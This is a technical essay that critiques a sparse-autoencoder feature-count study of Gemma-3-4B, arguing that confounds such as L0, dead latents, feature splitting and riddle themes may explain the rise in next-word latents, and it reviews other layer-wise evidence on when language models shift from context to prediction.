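The figures per noun are the counts divided by 426. They are minimum averages, because a latent active before several nouns is counted only once. If each of the 3,500 latents at layer 24 were active before ten nouns, an average of 82 would be active before each noun. Some latents are shared, since each candidate feature is active before at least five nouns.

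The number of candidate features follows a different pattern. It increases slightly but noticeably after layer 15, then stays level until the last layer, where it jumps. The total number of specific features does not jump there. Since candidates are part of that total, the number of specific features that are not candidates must fall by about as much as the number of candidates rises. The last layer therefore has about as many latents that respond before the nouns as the layers just below it, but more of them respond before several nouns of one category. This might reflect the model's prediction or the last layer's unusual position in the network, and we cannot tell which from the count.

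### The missing settings

Chlapanis and colleagues state that they used the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, but not which dictionary width or L0 they used for the two curves. They may have used the same settings as for the example latents in their appendix, which are at layers 22 and 29. The appendix links these examples to dictionaries with about 16,000 latents on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting SAE latents. Neuronpedia lists the layer 22 dictionary as a "medium" L0 version, which means an L0 of 30 to 60 according to the description of Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the collection of SAEs for the instruction-tuned model.

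That setting cannot have produced the whole curve, because it exists only for layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. (Chlapanis and colleagues list layer 16 instead of 17 among the layers that Neuronpedia covers. If this is a numbering error, it would shift the curve by only 3 per cent of the model's depth.) If the curve uses the same setting throughout, it must be one of the four available at every layer, which combine about 16,000 or 256,000 latents with an L0 of 10 or 100. Otherwise, some layers have a different L0 from their neighbours. This would be awkward because the rapid rise begins at layer 17, one of the four layers with extra settings.

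Google recommends the medium-L0 SAEs from the four selected layers for most purposes other than tracing full circuits. Counting features across every layer requires other SAEs, because these cover only four.

A count of 3,500 latents is about a fifth of the smaller dictionary but little more than 1 per cent of the larger one. In the smaller dictionary, a substantial part of the latents therefore responds consistently before at least one of 426 nouns.

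L0 also limits how many latents can count for one noun. If the positions before the nouns are typical, an L0 of 10 yields about 100 activations across ten sentences. A latent must be active in at least five of the ten sentences to have a non-zero median, so at most about 20 latents can count for that noun. With an L0 of 100, the maximum is about 200. The average noun at layer 24 thus has between 8.2 and 20 consistently active latents if L0 is 10, and between 8.2 and 200 if L0 is 100. This limit might partly explain the plateau at an L0 of 10, but an L0 of 100 would leave room for many more latents.

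The rise in the count still holds if the settings were the same at every layer, but the absolute numbers have no fixed interpretation. It would be wrong to say that "the model has 3,500 features for the next word at layer 24", even if all of those latents really were next-word latents, because another dictionary would give another number.

### From a rising count to a decision

Chlapanis and colleagues interpret the curve for specific features as a change in what the model is doing. They write that up to layers 15 to 17, the model seems to be mostly encoding the previous and current tokens and understanding their context, so it has few features for the content of the next token. They take the rise from layer 17 and the plateau from layer 24 as a sign that "the model starts making decisions about the next word".

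They interpret the candidate features differently. They hypothesize that these are mostly responsible for the *category* of the next word, which depends on the theme and context of the sentence so far. Specific features would have more to do with particular choices that follow from linguistic or reasoning rules. In the birthday riddle, a candidate feature might represent that something emotional is coming, while specific features would favour "surprise" over "shock".

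This division does not fit the curves very well. If the model selected a category and then a word within it, the category features should become numerous first. They do begin to increase slightly earlier than the specific features, after layer 15, but their largest increase comes at the last layer, nine layers after the specific features have levelled off. Only the final output step remains after that layer, so a category selected there could not guide the selection of a word at layer 24.

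The two readings also depend on a distinction between candidate and specific features that the selection rule hardly supports. The same test identifies both groups, which differ only in the number and category of their nouns. If the theme of the riddles can activate a latent before five social nouns, the particular situation described in the riddles for "surprise" can activate another latent before that noun alone. Chlapanis and colleagues accept that theme influences candidate features, and it is hard to see why specific features would be exempt.

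They are more cautious about the SAE results than the remark about decisions suggests. In discussing the project's limitations, they describe SAE features as approximations of what a model represents, not complete decompositions. Information can be present in the model even if the SAE has no feature for it. They therefore treat the results as exploratory evidence to accompany the behavioural findings, not as a basis for strong claims about mechanisms. The same caution applies to the low counts in the first half of the model. Those layers may hold little information about the next word, or these dictionaries may not isolate it.

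The claim about decisions is nevertheless worth examining, because it is a natural conclusion to draw from such a curve. Chlapanis and colleagues do not set out the argument step by step, but it needs three premises:

1. A latent that is active before the same noun in different contexts is tied to that noun.
2. The number of such latents in a layer tracks how much information about the next word the layer holds.
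3. Where this information increases, the model is deciding on the next word.

If all three are true, the count implies that most of the decision happens between layers 17 and 24, roughly from the middle of Gemma-3-4B to three-quarters of the way up.

The study gives the most support to the link between a latent and a noun. Taking the median over different riddles removes latents that respond only to one situation or phrasing. For some candidate features, Chlapanis and colleagues also measured how strongly each was active when the model was about to list a word's properties, and compared this with human ratings of the word. For most kinds of meaning, such as emotion or taste, the best-matching latents had correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 with the human ratings. The examples at layer 22 include a latent for edible foods and another for family relations, according to descriptions that Claude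 Opus 4.6 generated from their activations. But most of the highly correlated latents had no obvious meaning.

An intervention gave further support. For each of five broad dimensions, Chlapanis and colleagues fixed the activation of the most highly correlated latent at a high value, usually twice its median for the noun that activated it most. The model then listed properties of abstract words as before. Fixing the social latent increased social properties by 14.7 per cent. The corresponding increases were 9.4 per cent for the internal-state latent and about 5 per cent for each of the sensory and motor latents. Fixing a latent for magnitude, which covers space, quantity and time, increased verbal associations by only 1.7 per cent.

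These latents can influence which words the model produces, so they do more than record the text. But the experiment tested only five latents, chosen for their high correlations, so it gives little evidence about the thousands of others. It tested the five latents' link to a broad kind of meaning, not whether a latent active before "surprise" promotes "surprise". The latents also tended to be active on words related to their dimension, as one would expect if they partly represent the text so far.

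The argument still holds if some of the specific features have no real link to the coming noun. Suppose 500 of them at every layer merely reflected the grammar of the riddles. Subtracting these would leave 1,000 at layer 17 and 3,000 at layer 24, an even steeper relative rise. The conclusion is in doubt only if such features become more common with depth, for instance because deeper layers represent the theme of a riddle in finer detail. Part or all of the increase could then come from better representation of the text so far, which the timing test would count as information about the next word.

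Chlapanis and colleagues did not measure how well the noun could be predicted from each layer's vector, so the study offers no separate evidence that information rises with the number of latents. A single latent could identify "surprise" as reliably as twenty weaker ones.

The last premise moves from a claim about the information in a layer to a claim about when the next word is chosen. A layer might strongly favour "surprise" while later layers could still replace it with "party". Finding out when the choice becomes final would require changing the vector at different depths and checking whether the output still changes. The steering experiment changed one latent for each dimension to check what those latents represent, not to compare layers.

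## What a feature count can and cannot measure

Inferring a decision about the next word from the Gemma-3-4B curve assumes that each counted latent is tied to its noun and that the count tracks how much information about the next word a layer holds. But a latent can pass the filter for other reasons, and the number that pass depends on the SAE as well as the model.

### Latents that pass by chance

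Suppose a latent is active at a fixed share $p$ of positions, whatever the text. For a noun with ten riddles it needs at least five activations, which has the probability

$$q = \sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{10-k}.$$

The probability of passing for at least one of the 426 nouns is then $1-(1-q)^{426}$. The average noun kept only 8.3 riddles, and with eight riddles four activations are enough, so luck plays a larger part than the nominal ten suggest:

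| Share of positions where the latent is active | Passes for at least one noun, ten riddles each | Passes for at least one noun, eight riddles each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 88% |
| 5% | 3% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.03% |

The shares of positions at which each latent in a dictionary is active add up to the dictionary's L0. With an L0 of 100, at most 1,000 latents could be active at 10 per cent of positions, and only if all the others were never active. Even this unrealistic dictionary would yield only about 500 latents by chance with ten riddles per noun, or 880 with eight. The actual count reaches 3,500, so chance cannot explain most of it.

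The exception is any noun that lost nearly all its riddles. The script rejected 739 of the 4,260 planned sentences. If a noun had only two left, a latent active in just one of them would have a non-zero median, so every latent active in either sentence would count, up to 200 at an L0 of 100. Ten such nouns could contribute close to 2,000 latents. Requiring a minimum number of riddles per noun would remove the problem. The sentences are public, so anyone can check how the losses are distributed across nouns.

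Real latents depend on the text, and many of the riddles probably end in the same small words. If 40 per cent ended in "a", a latent active at every "a" would pass for about 37 per cent of the nouns, or 156 of them. It would also look selective, because it would be active more often for nouns that take "a" than for nouns like "justice". But Arad and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, latents that record the current word are most common in the lower layers. Such latents would therefore raise the count most in those layers, where it is actually lowest.

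### One prompt, ten riddles

A more serious problem is that the riddles for a noun may have more in common than their theme and last word, because Chlapanis and colleagues had Gemini write all ten in a single answer. They also set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable token at each step. If half of the riddles for "surprise" have somebody hiding, as the birthday riddle does, a latent for hiding will have a non-zero median.

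Such latents matter to the argument only if they become more common with depth. A model needs several layers to work out what a riddle describes. The words "forgot" and "birthday" are available in the lowest layers, but the model needs attention to combine them into "friends pretend to forget a birthday". The number of latents for such situations could therefore rise towards the middle of the model, as the feature count does. No experiment on Gemma-3-4B has established whether it does.

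The existing data can partly test whether the requested themes caused the rise. The prompt for the abstract nouns contained no theme, so if the themes were the cause, the rise should be weaker for these nouns. A similar rise would not be conclusive, because the abstract riddles still contain clues chosen to suggest the noun.

A proper control has to vary theme and noun separately, as in these invented examples:

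| | Next word "surprise" | Next word "cake" |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday theme | Her friends hid in the dark because they had planned a … | She made a wish and blew out the candles on the … |
| Other theme | The army attacked at dawn and took the enemy by … | The bride and groom picked up a knife and cut the … |

A birthday latent would be active across the top row, and a latent tied to "surprise" would be active down the left column. One row per theme would not be enough, because a latent for hiding might respond to both the friends and the army. The experimenter would need many themes for each noun and many nouns for each theme.

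Even then, the separation would be imperfect, because the model computes the vector from the text, and changing the expected noun requires changing some of the text. Words with two unrelated meanings would separate them best. A riddle about money and a riddle about rivers can both end in "bank" while sharing almost no clues. A latent active in both is probably tied to the next token and would not have to represent a concept.

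### What the total adds up

Even if every counted latent is tied to an upcoming noun, the total could be a poor measure of information, because it counts each latent once no matter how many nouns it precedes.

Suppose two layers each have an L0 of 100. In the lower layer, the same 40 latents are consistently active before every noun, so the count is 40. In the upper layer, only eight latents are consistently active before each noun, but no two nouns share any, so the count for the 426 nouns is 426 × 8 = 3,408. The upper layer's count is 85 times as high, although it has only one-fifth as many consistent latents per noun.

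We would expect sharing to fall in a layer that distinguishes between nouns, so the increase isn't meaningless. But sharing would also fall if the layer distinguished more finely between the nouns' themes. Publishing the average number of consistent latents per noun next to the total would at least show which of the two quantities had changed.

The sparsity penalty can also hide information that is present. In the simplest version of the JumpReLU loss, a latent whose direction is at right angles to all the others reduces the squared error by $s^2$ when it is active with strength $s$, and adds a penalty of $\lambda$. Training therefore favours leaving it on only if

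$$s > \sqrt{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.49$, the cut-off is 0.7. Suppose the model's direction for "surprise" has a strength of 0.5 at layer 14, 0.6 at layer 16 and 0.8 at layer 18, while the overall size of the vector stays the same. The latent then adds 0, 0 and 1 to the count at those layers. Measuring the vector along that direction could still identify the word at all three layers if the readings for other words stayed well below 0.5. If hundreds of nouns strengthened at about the same pace, they would cross the cut-off within a few layers of one another, and a gradual change in the model would appear as a steep rise in the count. This is probably the best reason to doubt that anything starts at layer 17.

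### One feature, several latents

The number of latents for one feature isn't fixed either. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier SAE collection for Gemma 2, which includes dictionaries of different widths for the same layer. It also discusses *feature splitting*, in which one latent in a narrow dictionary corresponds to several specialised latents in a wider one. For example, a latent for surprises might become separate latents for surprise parties, surprise attacks and surprising news. A wider dictionary may therefore use some of its extra latents to subdivide what a narrower one already captured.

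The five-in-ten rule makes the effect of splitting hard to predict. A latent active in all ten riddles adds one to the count. If it splits into two latents active in five riddles each, they add two, but if it splits into three active in four, three and three riddles, they add nothing. Lieberum and colleagues found that most latents were active less often as the dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B grew from about 16,000 to about 524,000 latents, so in a very wide dictionary more of them could be active in fewer than five riddles. However, the riddles for a noun may be similar enough that one specialised latent is active in most of them.

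We do not know how much splitting occurs at each layer of Gemma-3-4B. SAE training gives latents to whatever is frequent and large in a layer's vectors. If the vectors in the upper layers differed mainly by their likely next word, training would probably split next-word features more finely there. The rise in the count would then have a real cause, but the size of the rise would partly depend on how the SAE allocates its latents.

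Some relevant latents may also switch off when the wording changes. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, mainly on the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 270 million parameters. They put up to five adjectives in front of a noun, in 200 sequences of increasingly specific phrases, and checked which latents remained active at the noun. Some of the original latents switched off, and Bolik and colleagues concluded that sets of active latents do not simply add up as descriptions become more detailed. For example, the latents active for "yellow shovel" may not include all those active for "shovel". They tested only the noun itself, not the position before it. If the same happens there, a latent that does represent the coming noun could fail the median test because it is inactive in half the riddles.

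### Does L0 change with depth?

L0 limits how many latents can pass, and the values of 10 and 100 for the SAEs that cover every layer are nominal. On the page accompanying the Gemma-3-4B files, McDougall and colleagues give target ranges of 10 to 20 for the small setting and 60 to 150 for the large one. The exact value for each SAE is in its configuration file.

The count of specific features rises by a factor of 2.3 between layers 17 and 24. L0 would rise by a factor of 2.5 if it drifted from the bottom of the large range to the top, and by a factor of 2 across the small range. If the count were proportional to L0, a drift across the large range could produce the entire increase with no change in what the model represents. Before interpreting the curve, one should therefore compare the configured L0 values and measure how many latents are active at the end of the riddles, since the average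 over ordinary text may not apply there.

L0 can vary a great deal between layers, as it does in the tools for an earlier model. Lieberum and colleagues also trained *transcoders* for the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but predicts a feed-forward network's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. *Variation of average L0 across layers*, posted by the user sjgerstner on Hugging Face, the website that hosts the files, lists the L0 of the sparsest transcoder at each layer. In the lower layers the values lie between 49 and 95. They fall from 88 at layer 10 to 5 at layer 11, stay at 15 or below up to layer 22, and then climb to 41 at the last layer. The file listing for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* confirms the value of 95 for layer 6, where the denser versions have an L0 of 176 and 329.

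A count of active latents made with the sparsest transcoders would probably collapse just before the middle of the model and then recover strongly towards the top. The transcoders alone cause an eightfold rise over those later layers, which might easily be mistaken for the model turning to prediction.

A maintainer told sjgerstner that the training had not aimed at a particular L0 for each layer, and attributed the drop to differences between layers combined with adjusted sparsity settings in the later ones. When asked where the report documented the adjustment, the maintainer pointed to section 4.2 and called the explanation an interpretation. The sentence in question is actually in section 4.3, and describes how Google trained a series of SAEs of different widths, with several sparsity settings, on the residual stream after layer 12 of the smaller model and layer 20 of the larger one. It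 isn't about transcoders and doesn't describe a change of settings from layer 12 upwards, so the cause of the drop remains undocumented.

### When L0 is too low

An L0 that is the same at every layer may still be wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied what happens when an SAE has fewer active latents than the data have active features. They generated data from five known features, each present 40 per cent of the time, so two were present on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. A second SAE started from this correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each absorbed part of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, these latents absorbed a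 negative part of it.

In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many correct. Mixing features can reduce the reconstruction error because one latent can then partly represent two features. At an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true features, so the usual training objective favors the wrong dictionary.

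Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso relied on indirect evidence. They trained SAEs with many different L0 values on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and tested them on more than 100 tasks in which a simple classifier predicted a label from a few latents. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. At layer 12, with JumpReLU SAEs, a measure of how strongly latents overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 250 to 300. They caution that this measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is much too low than at finding the best one. The best L0 for Gemma-3-4B may differ, but 10 looks very low compared with these values, and even 100 may be too low.

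For the riddles, this problem makes the theme confound worse. If surprises and birthdays often occur together in the training text, a low-L0 latent for "surprise" may contain part of the birthday direction, so it could be active at the end of a birthday riddle whose answer is "cake". If the number of features present differs between layers, a constant L0 will also mix features more at some layers than at others. It is therefore better to repeat the count at several L0 values than to fix one.

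### Dead latents

A dictionary can also contain *dead* latents, which are never active. If the lower layers had many dead latents and the upper layers few, the number of latents available to count would rise with depth.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many dead latents to the average of the vectors on which an SAE trains. Let $\mu$ be that average and $w$ a latent's encoder direction. With biases at zero, the latent's raw output is

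$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first term is the same for every input. If it is strongly negative, no variation in the second term can lift the output above zero, and the latent is dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, which compares the size of the average with the typical variation around it. For a randomly initialised SAE tested on 100,000 samples, they derive that a share of about

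$$\Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

of the latents can never rise above zero, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 0.001 per cent at $\gamma = 1$, 20 per cent at $\gamma = 5$ and 39 per cent at $\gamma = 15$. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and this kind of death was 0.82.

Their most relevant example is ESM3, a model of proteins. With identical SAEs and settings, over 80 per cent of latents were dead in its early layers and under 20 per cent in its later ones. In a dictionary of 16,000, the number of live latents would rise from under 3,200 to over 12,800. If a constant share of live latents passed the median test, the count would more than quadruple for this reason alone.

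SAEs trained on language models seem much less prone to this kind of latent death. For every language model they trained SAEs on, Simon and colleagues found settings that left no latents dead. However, none was a Gemma model, and they worked mainly with SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active. Starting an SAE's bias at the average vector prevents this kind of death, but Lieberum and colleagues started the biases of their Gemma 2 SAEs at zero. In any case, a simple way to correct the count is to run each layer's SAE on ordinary text, count the latents that are ever active, and compare the layers.

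### Massive activations

A few coordinates of a language model's vectors can take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first. These *massive activations* can make a single direction account for most of the variation in a layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs several times on each of ten language models, changing only the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction with many different combinations of latents, and each run learned a different combination.

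The latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions were the least reproducible. In each of the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance, the usual measure of quality, but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

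These problems were mostly absent in Gemma 2. In its two smaller versions, 87 and 92 per cent of the top 50 latents recurred across runs. For the published Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. By their formula, about half of the variance lies in that one direction, far less than in Qwen but not negligible. The dominant direction's share of variance can also vary with depth. In the language model Pythia-1.4B, it was 93 to 94 per cent at layers 3 and 12 but 11 per cent at the last layer.

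The latents that rebuild the dominant direction are too few to explain the Gemma-3-4B curve, where the count rises by 2,000. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 such latents, and doubling the width of the GPT-2 dictionary did not increase their number. A more important finding here is that only 44 to 68 per cent of all latents recurred with a different seed, even after Delisle and Tan had dealt with the dominant direction. Much of any list of specific features may therefore be particular to one training run. The total number of features could still be stable across runs, but one dictionary per layer is not enough to show that.

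### What these faults would not easily produce

In Gemma-3-4B, the number of specific features more than doubled between layers 17 and 24, while the number of candidate features stayed level. This difference is the best defence of the result. An upward drift in L0 would make more latents of every kind active, which should raise both counts, and so should a fall in the number of dead latents. Whatever caused the rise added latents that respond before a few nouns, and hardly any that respond before many nouns of one category.

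These explanations also fit the plateau poorly. A drift in L0 would have to begin near layer 17 and stop near layer 24, and the number of dead latents would have to fall over the same layers. Because the nouns, riddles and rule are the same at every layer, chance activations should contribute about equally at each one unless the latents' firing rates change.

Feature splitting and finer representation of themes are harder to dismiss, since both would add narrow latents without adding broad ones. The sparsity cut-off could produce the same pattern if directions for individual nouns strengthened gradually while broader ones were already above it. These are the explanations that further checks most need to address:

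| Check | What it requires | Result expected if the rise reflects the coming noun |
|---|---|---|
| Measure L0 at the end of the riddles | Published SAEs | The count still rises after adjusting for L0 |
| Repeat the count with both widths and both L0 settings | Published SAEs | All four curves rise and level off at similar layers |
| Count the living latents at each layer | Published SAEs | Little change between layers 17 and 24 |
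| Shuffle the nouns within each theme | Published SAEs and riddles | The shuffled count is much lower and rises less |
| Keep the theme and change the noun | New riddles | Most of the added latents follow the noun |
| Train SAEs with other random seeds | New SAEs | Different latents, but similar totals |

The shuffle should probably come first, because it needs no new text or SAEs. One would pool the riddles for, say, the ten taste nouns, divide them at random into ten groups of the original sizes, and count the features again. The riddles in each new group would still share the theme, the riddle form and the usual small words, but no longer a final noun. If the count rose as steeply between layers 17 and 24 as it did for the original groups, the original rise would be no evidence that the model represents the coming noun. If the count stayed flat, that would rule out the broad theme as the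 cause, and the main alternative explanation would be the clues for each particular noun.

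## Other measures of the shift from context to prediction

If Gemma-3-4B shifts from representing the text so far to predicting the next word around its middle layers, the shift should also appear in measurements that don't use riddles or count latents. Researchers have made such measurements since 2019, though mostly on other models.

### Information about the input and the output

An early version of the claim came from Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained language models with six layers and measured how much the vector at a position reveals about the token there, and how much about the next one. Their measure was mutual information:

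$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if knowing $A$ does not help to guess $B$, and one bit if it determines which of two equally likely values $B$ has.

The formula works only with values that recur, and a vector of 512 numbers almost never recurs. Voita and colleagues therefore collected the vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and replaced each vector with its cluster number. Information about the current token fell from the bottom layer to the top, while information about the next token rose.

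They also trained the same architecture to fill in masked words, so the output was the token at the same position. In that model, information about the input token fell at first but recovered in the top two layers. The shift towards the next token therefore comes from training the model to predict it, not from the architecture.

Clusters cannot establish Voita and colleagues' conclusion that information about the past "gets lost". Suppose one coordinate of a vector is +10 or −10 depending on the current word, and another is +1 or −1 depending on the next word. Two clusters would separate the vectors by the first coordinate. The cluster number would carry one bit about the current word and nothing about the next, even though anyone could read the next word off the second coordinate. With 10,000 clusters the problem is milder, but the curves still mainly show which information dominates the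 vector. The same applies to their second test, which measured how often a vector's nearest neighbours came from the same word and gave a very similar curve.

However, information about the context can rise across the layers before it declines. Voita and colleagues also used grammatical labels that specify what a word combines with on its left and on its right. In the language model, information about the left-hand part of the label first increased, then decreased as information about the right-hand part formed. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) describes a similar rise and fall in models trained on artificial sequences. Earlier tokens became easier to recover from the vector and then harder, and recovery peaked at a higher layer for more distant tokens.

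*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that the twelve language models it covers join word fragments into whole words mainly in the first 6 to 30 per cent of their layers.

There may also be middle layers in which neither the current token nor the next one dominates. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) decoded each layer's vector directly and found the input token in layers 0 to 6, the next token in layers 21 to 26, and nothing meaningful in between. Similarly, Arad and colleagues found low input scores and low output scores in the middle layers of Gemma 2. Apparently, a model can stop representing the current word in a form close to its embedding well before it represents the next word in a form close to the output.

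### Neurons that promote and suppress words

The decoder test can also be applied to neurons, without an SAE. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied it to each neuron in five copies of the 24-layer model GPT-2 Medium, each trained from different random starting weights. If $w_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream, $W_U\,w_{\text{out}}$ gives the neuron's direct effect on the logit of every token.

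To find neurons that affect a small set of tokens, they measured the shape of this list of effects with two standard statistics, kurtosis and skew. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from all the others. Skew is positive when those values lie above the others and negative when they lie below. For example, if a neuron raises the logits of 100 tokens out of 50,000 by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the kurtosis is about 500 and the skew about 22, compared with 3 and 0 for a normal distribution. If the neuron lowers those 100 logits instead, the kurtosis stays the same and the skew becomes about −22.

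Gurnee and colleagues call the first kind a *prediction neuron* and the second a *suppression neuron*. One prediction neuron raises the logits of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly used as years. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening bracket.

Prediction neurons became increasingly common from about halfway through the model, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. The pattern was highly consistent across the five copies, and largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues included the Pythia models to check that GPT-2's tied embeddings had not produced the pattern.

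This test is probably the best independent support for the Gemma-3-4B curve. It uses only the model's weights, so it cannot be influenced by the theme of a text or by an SAE's L0, dead latents or feature splitting. It also puts the start of the increase at almost the same relative depth as the curve does.

But like any decoder test, it ignores a neuron's effects through later layers, which can be large. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up, is about neurons that respond to the same inputs in separately trained copies of the model. Removing these neurons from the first layer damaged the predictions far more than removing them from deeper layers. The halfway point is therefore where neurons begin to favour particular output tokens directly, but it is weak evidence of where they begin to affect the prediction.

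Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by the inputs that activate them. Neurons that respond to one particular current token were mostly in the first two layers, and neurons that respond to the previous token were most common in layers 4 to 6. Neurons that respond to grammatical properties, such as negation or plurals, were not concentrated in any particular layers, so some neurons still represent the context as prediction neurons become more common.

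Suppression neurons show another weakness of the timing test. They are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress than when it doesn't. For instance, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is often active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines them with prediction neurons to get a better-calibrated estimate. If SAE latents can behave the same way, some of those that are reliably active before "surprise" may be making "surprise" *less* likely. The timing test would still count them as next-word latents, which is correct in the sense that they carry information about the next word.

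### Angles and lengths

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) combined interventions with measurements of the vectors. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

For the interventions, the models had to complete sentences such as "Four months from March is". Twelve intervals and twelve months gave 144 prompts, and the models' accuracy ranged from 70 to 95 per cent. Haim and McNamee tried to change the answer in two ways:

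- **Changing the input.** They took the average vector at "May" in a given layer, subtracted the average vector at "March", and added the difference to the vector at "March". The answer should then move from July to September.
- **Changing the prediction.** They averaged the vectors at the last position over all prompts that the model answered with "September", subtracted the average for "July", and added the difference at the last position.

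They measured how far the model's preference moved towards the new answer. Suppose the intervention lowers the logit for July, the original answer, from 12 to 9 and raises the logit for September, the new answer, from 7 to 10. The preference has then moved by $(10-9)-(7-12)=6$.

In all three models, changing the input had a larger effect than changing the prediction in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and a smaller effect in the last third. Changing the interval instead of the month also worked only in the early phase. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the boundary would be at about layer 21.

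Unlike the neuron counts, this result shows what the later layers use. However, the two interventions act at different positions. The vector at "March" stops affecting the output once attention has copied the month to the last position, and an intervention on the answer at the last position can't work until the model has computed that answer. The boundary therefore marks where these models finish a simple calendar calculation. An easier problem might need fewer layers, but Haim and McNamee tested no other task in this way.

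Their second analysis used sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For each pair of passages, they took the vectors at the fourth token from the end, which differed between passages, and measured the angle between the vectors, the straight-line distance between them, and how much the model's two predictions differed. The angle was unrelated to the difference between predictions in the early layers, but in the late phase, vectors at a smaller angle tended to give more similar predictions. When they shuffled the words in the passages, they found no consistent relation.

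Distance had no stable relation to the predictions at any depth. The reason lies in the lengths of the vectors, since

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2-2\,\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert\cos\theta.$$

Two vectors that point in the same direction, with lengths of 10 and 20, are 10 apart, but the angle between them is zero. Haim and McNamee conclude that in the late layers, angles encode the prediction, while lengths encode information about the token and its context that does not determine the prediction.

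The first half of this conclusion is well supported. Rotating the vector at the last position without changing its length was enough to change the answer in the last third of the layers, whereas changing only its length had no effect in any layer. The lack of an effect from length is almost inevitable at the very top, because the model normalises the final vector before computing the logits, which removes its length. The finding is more informative for the earlier layers of the last third.

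The second half of that claim is an inference. The lengths varied in a way unrelated to the predictions, but Haim and McNamee did not directly test what they encode. The early phase is also less well explained than the late one, because it is still unclear how the early layers store the month. Adding the full difference between two months had worked, but rotating the vector at the month or changing its length failed in every layer.

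### Latents for single words

Some latents respond to one word and its close variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular", rather than to a broad theme. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for such latents in six models. They found 364 in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and 331 of these (91 per cent) were in layer 0.

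This concentration is less remarkable than it sounds. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) used the same SAEs and took the vectors from before each layer. The vector at layer 0 holds only the token's embedding and position, so a latent has little else to represent.

In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, Cho and colleagues found single-word latents spread over the whole model, with no layer holding more than 6 per cent of them. But they used a different detector for this model, which compares each latent's decoder direction with all the token embeddings and selects latents for which one token stands out more than it does for 99 per cent of the latents in the same layer. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, this rule can select at most about 164 per layer. It selected between 51 and 157, so the rule partly explains the even spread. Because Gemma 2 uses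 the same embeddings for input and output, a latent selected in a late layer could just as well promote the word as record it.

The change after layer 0 is sharp in both models. Cho and colleagues counted a latent as matched if a latent in the next layer had a similar decoder direction, with a cosine of at least 0.3. In GPT-2 Small, 86.8 per cent of layer 0 latents had no match in layer 1, but only 16.0 per cent of layer 1 latents had no match in layer 2. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 82.8 and 51.9 per cent, and the unmatched share fell below 5 per cent in later layers.

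They also compared the 50 main directions of dictionaries from neighbouring layers, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). In GPT-2 Small, the alignment was 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and above 0.9 afterwards. In Gemma-2-2B, it began at 0.23, stayed between 0.34 and 0.42 for the next four steps, and averaged 0.51 after that. On both measures, the largest reorganisation comes at the bottom of the model, where it begins to mix in context, and there is no comparable break halfway up.

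Cho and colleagues then removed single-word latents and measured the logit of each latent's own word. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, this logit fell significantly more than when they removed other latents. In Gemma-2-2B with Google's SAEs, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. With another set of SAEs, the drops were 0.006 and 0.182. The direct effect on the output therefore grows gradually with depth.

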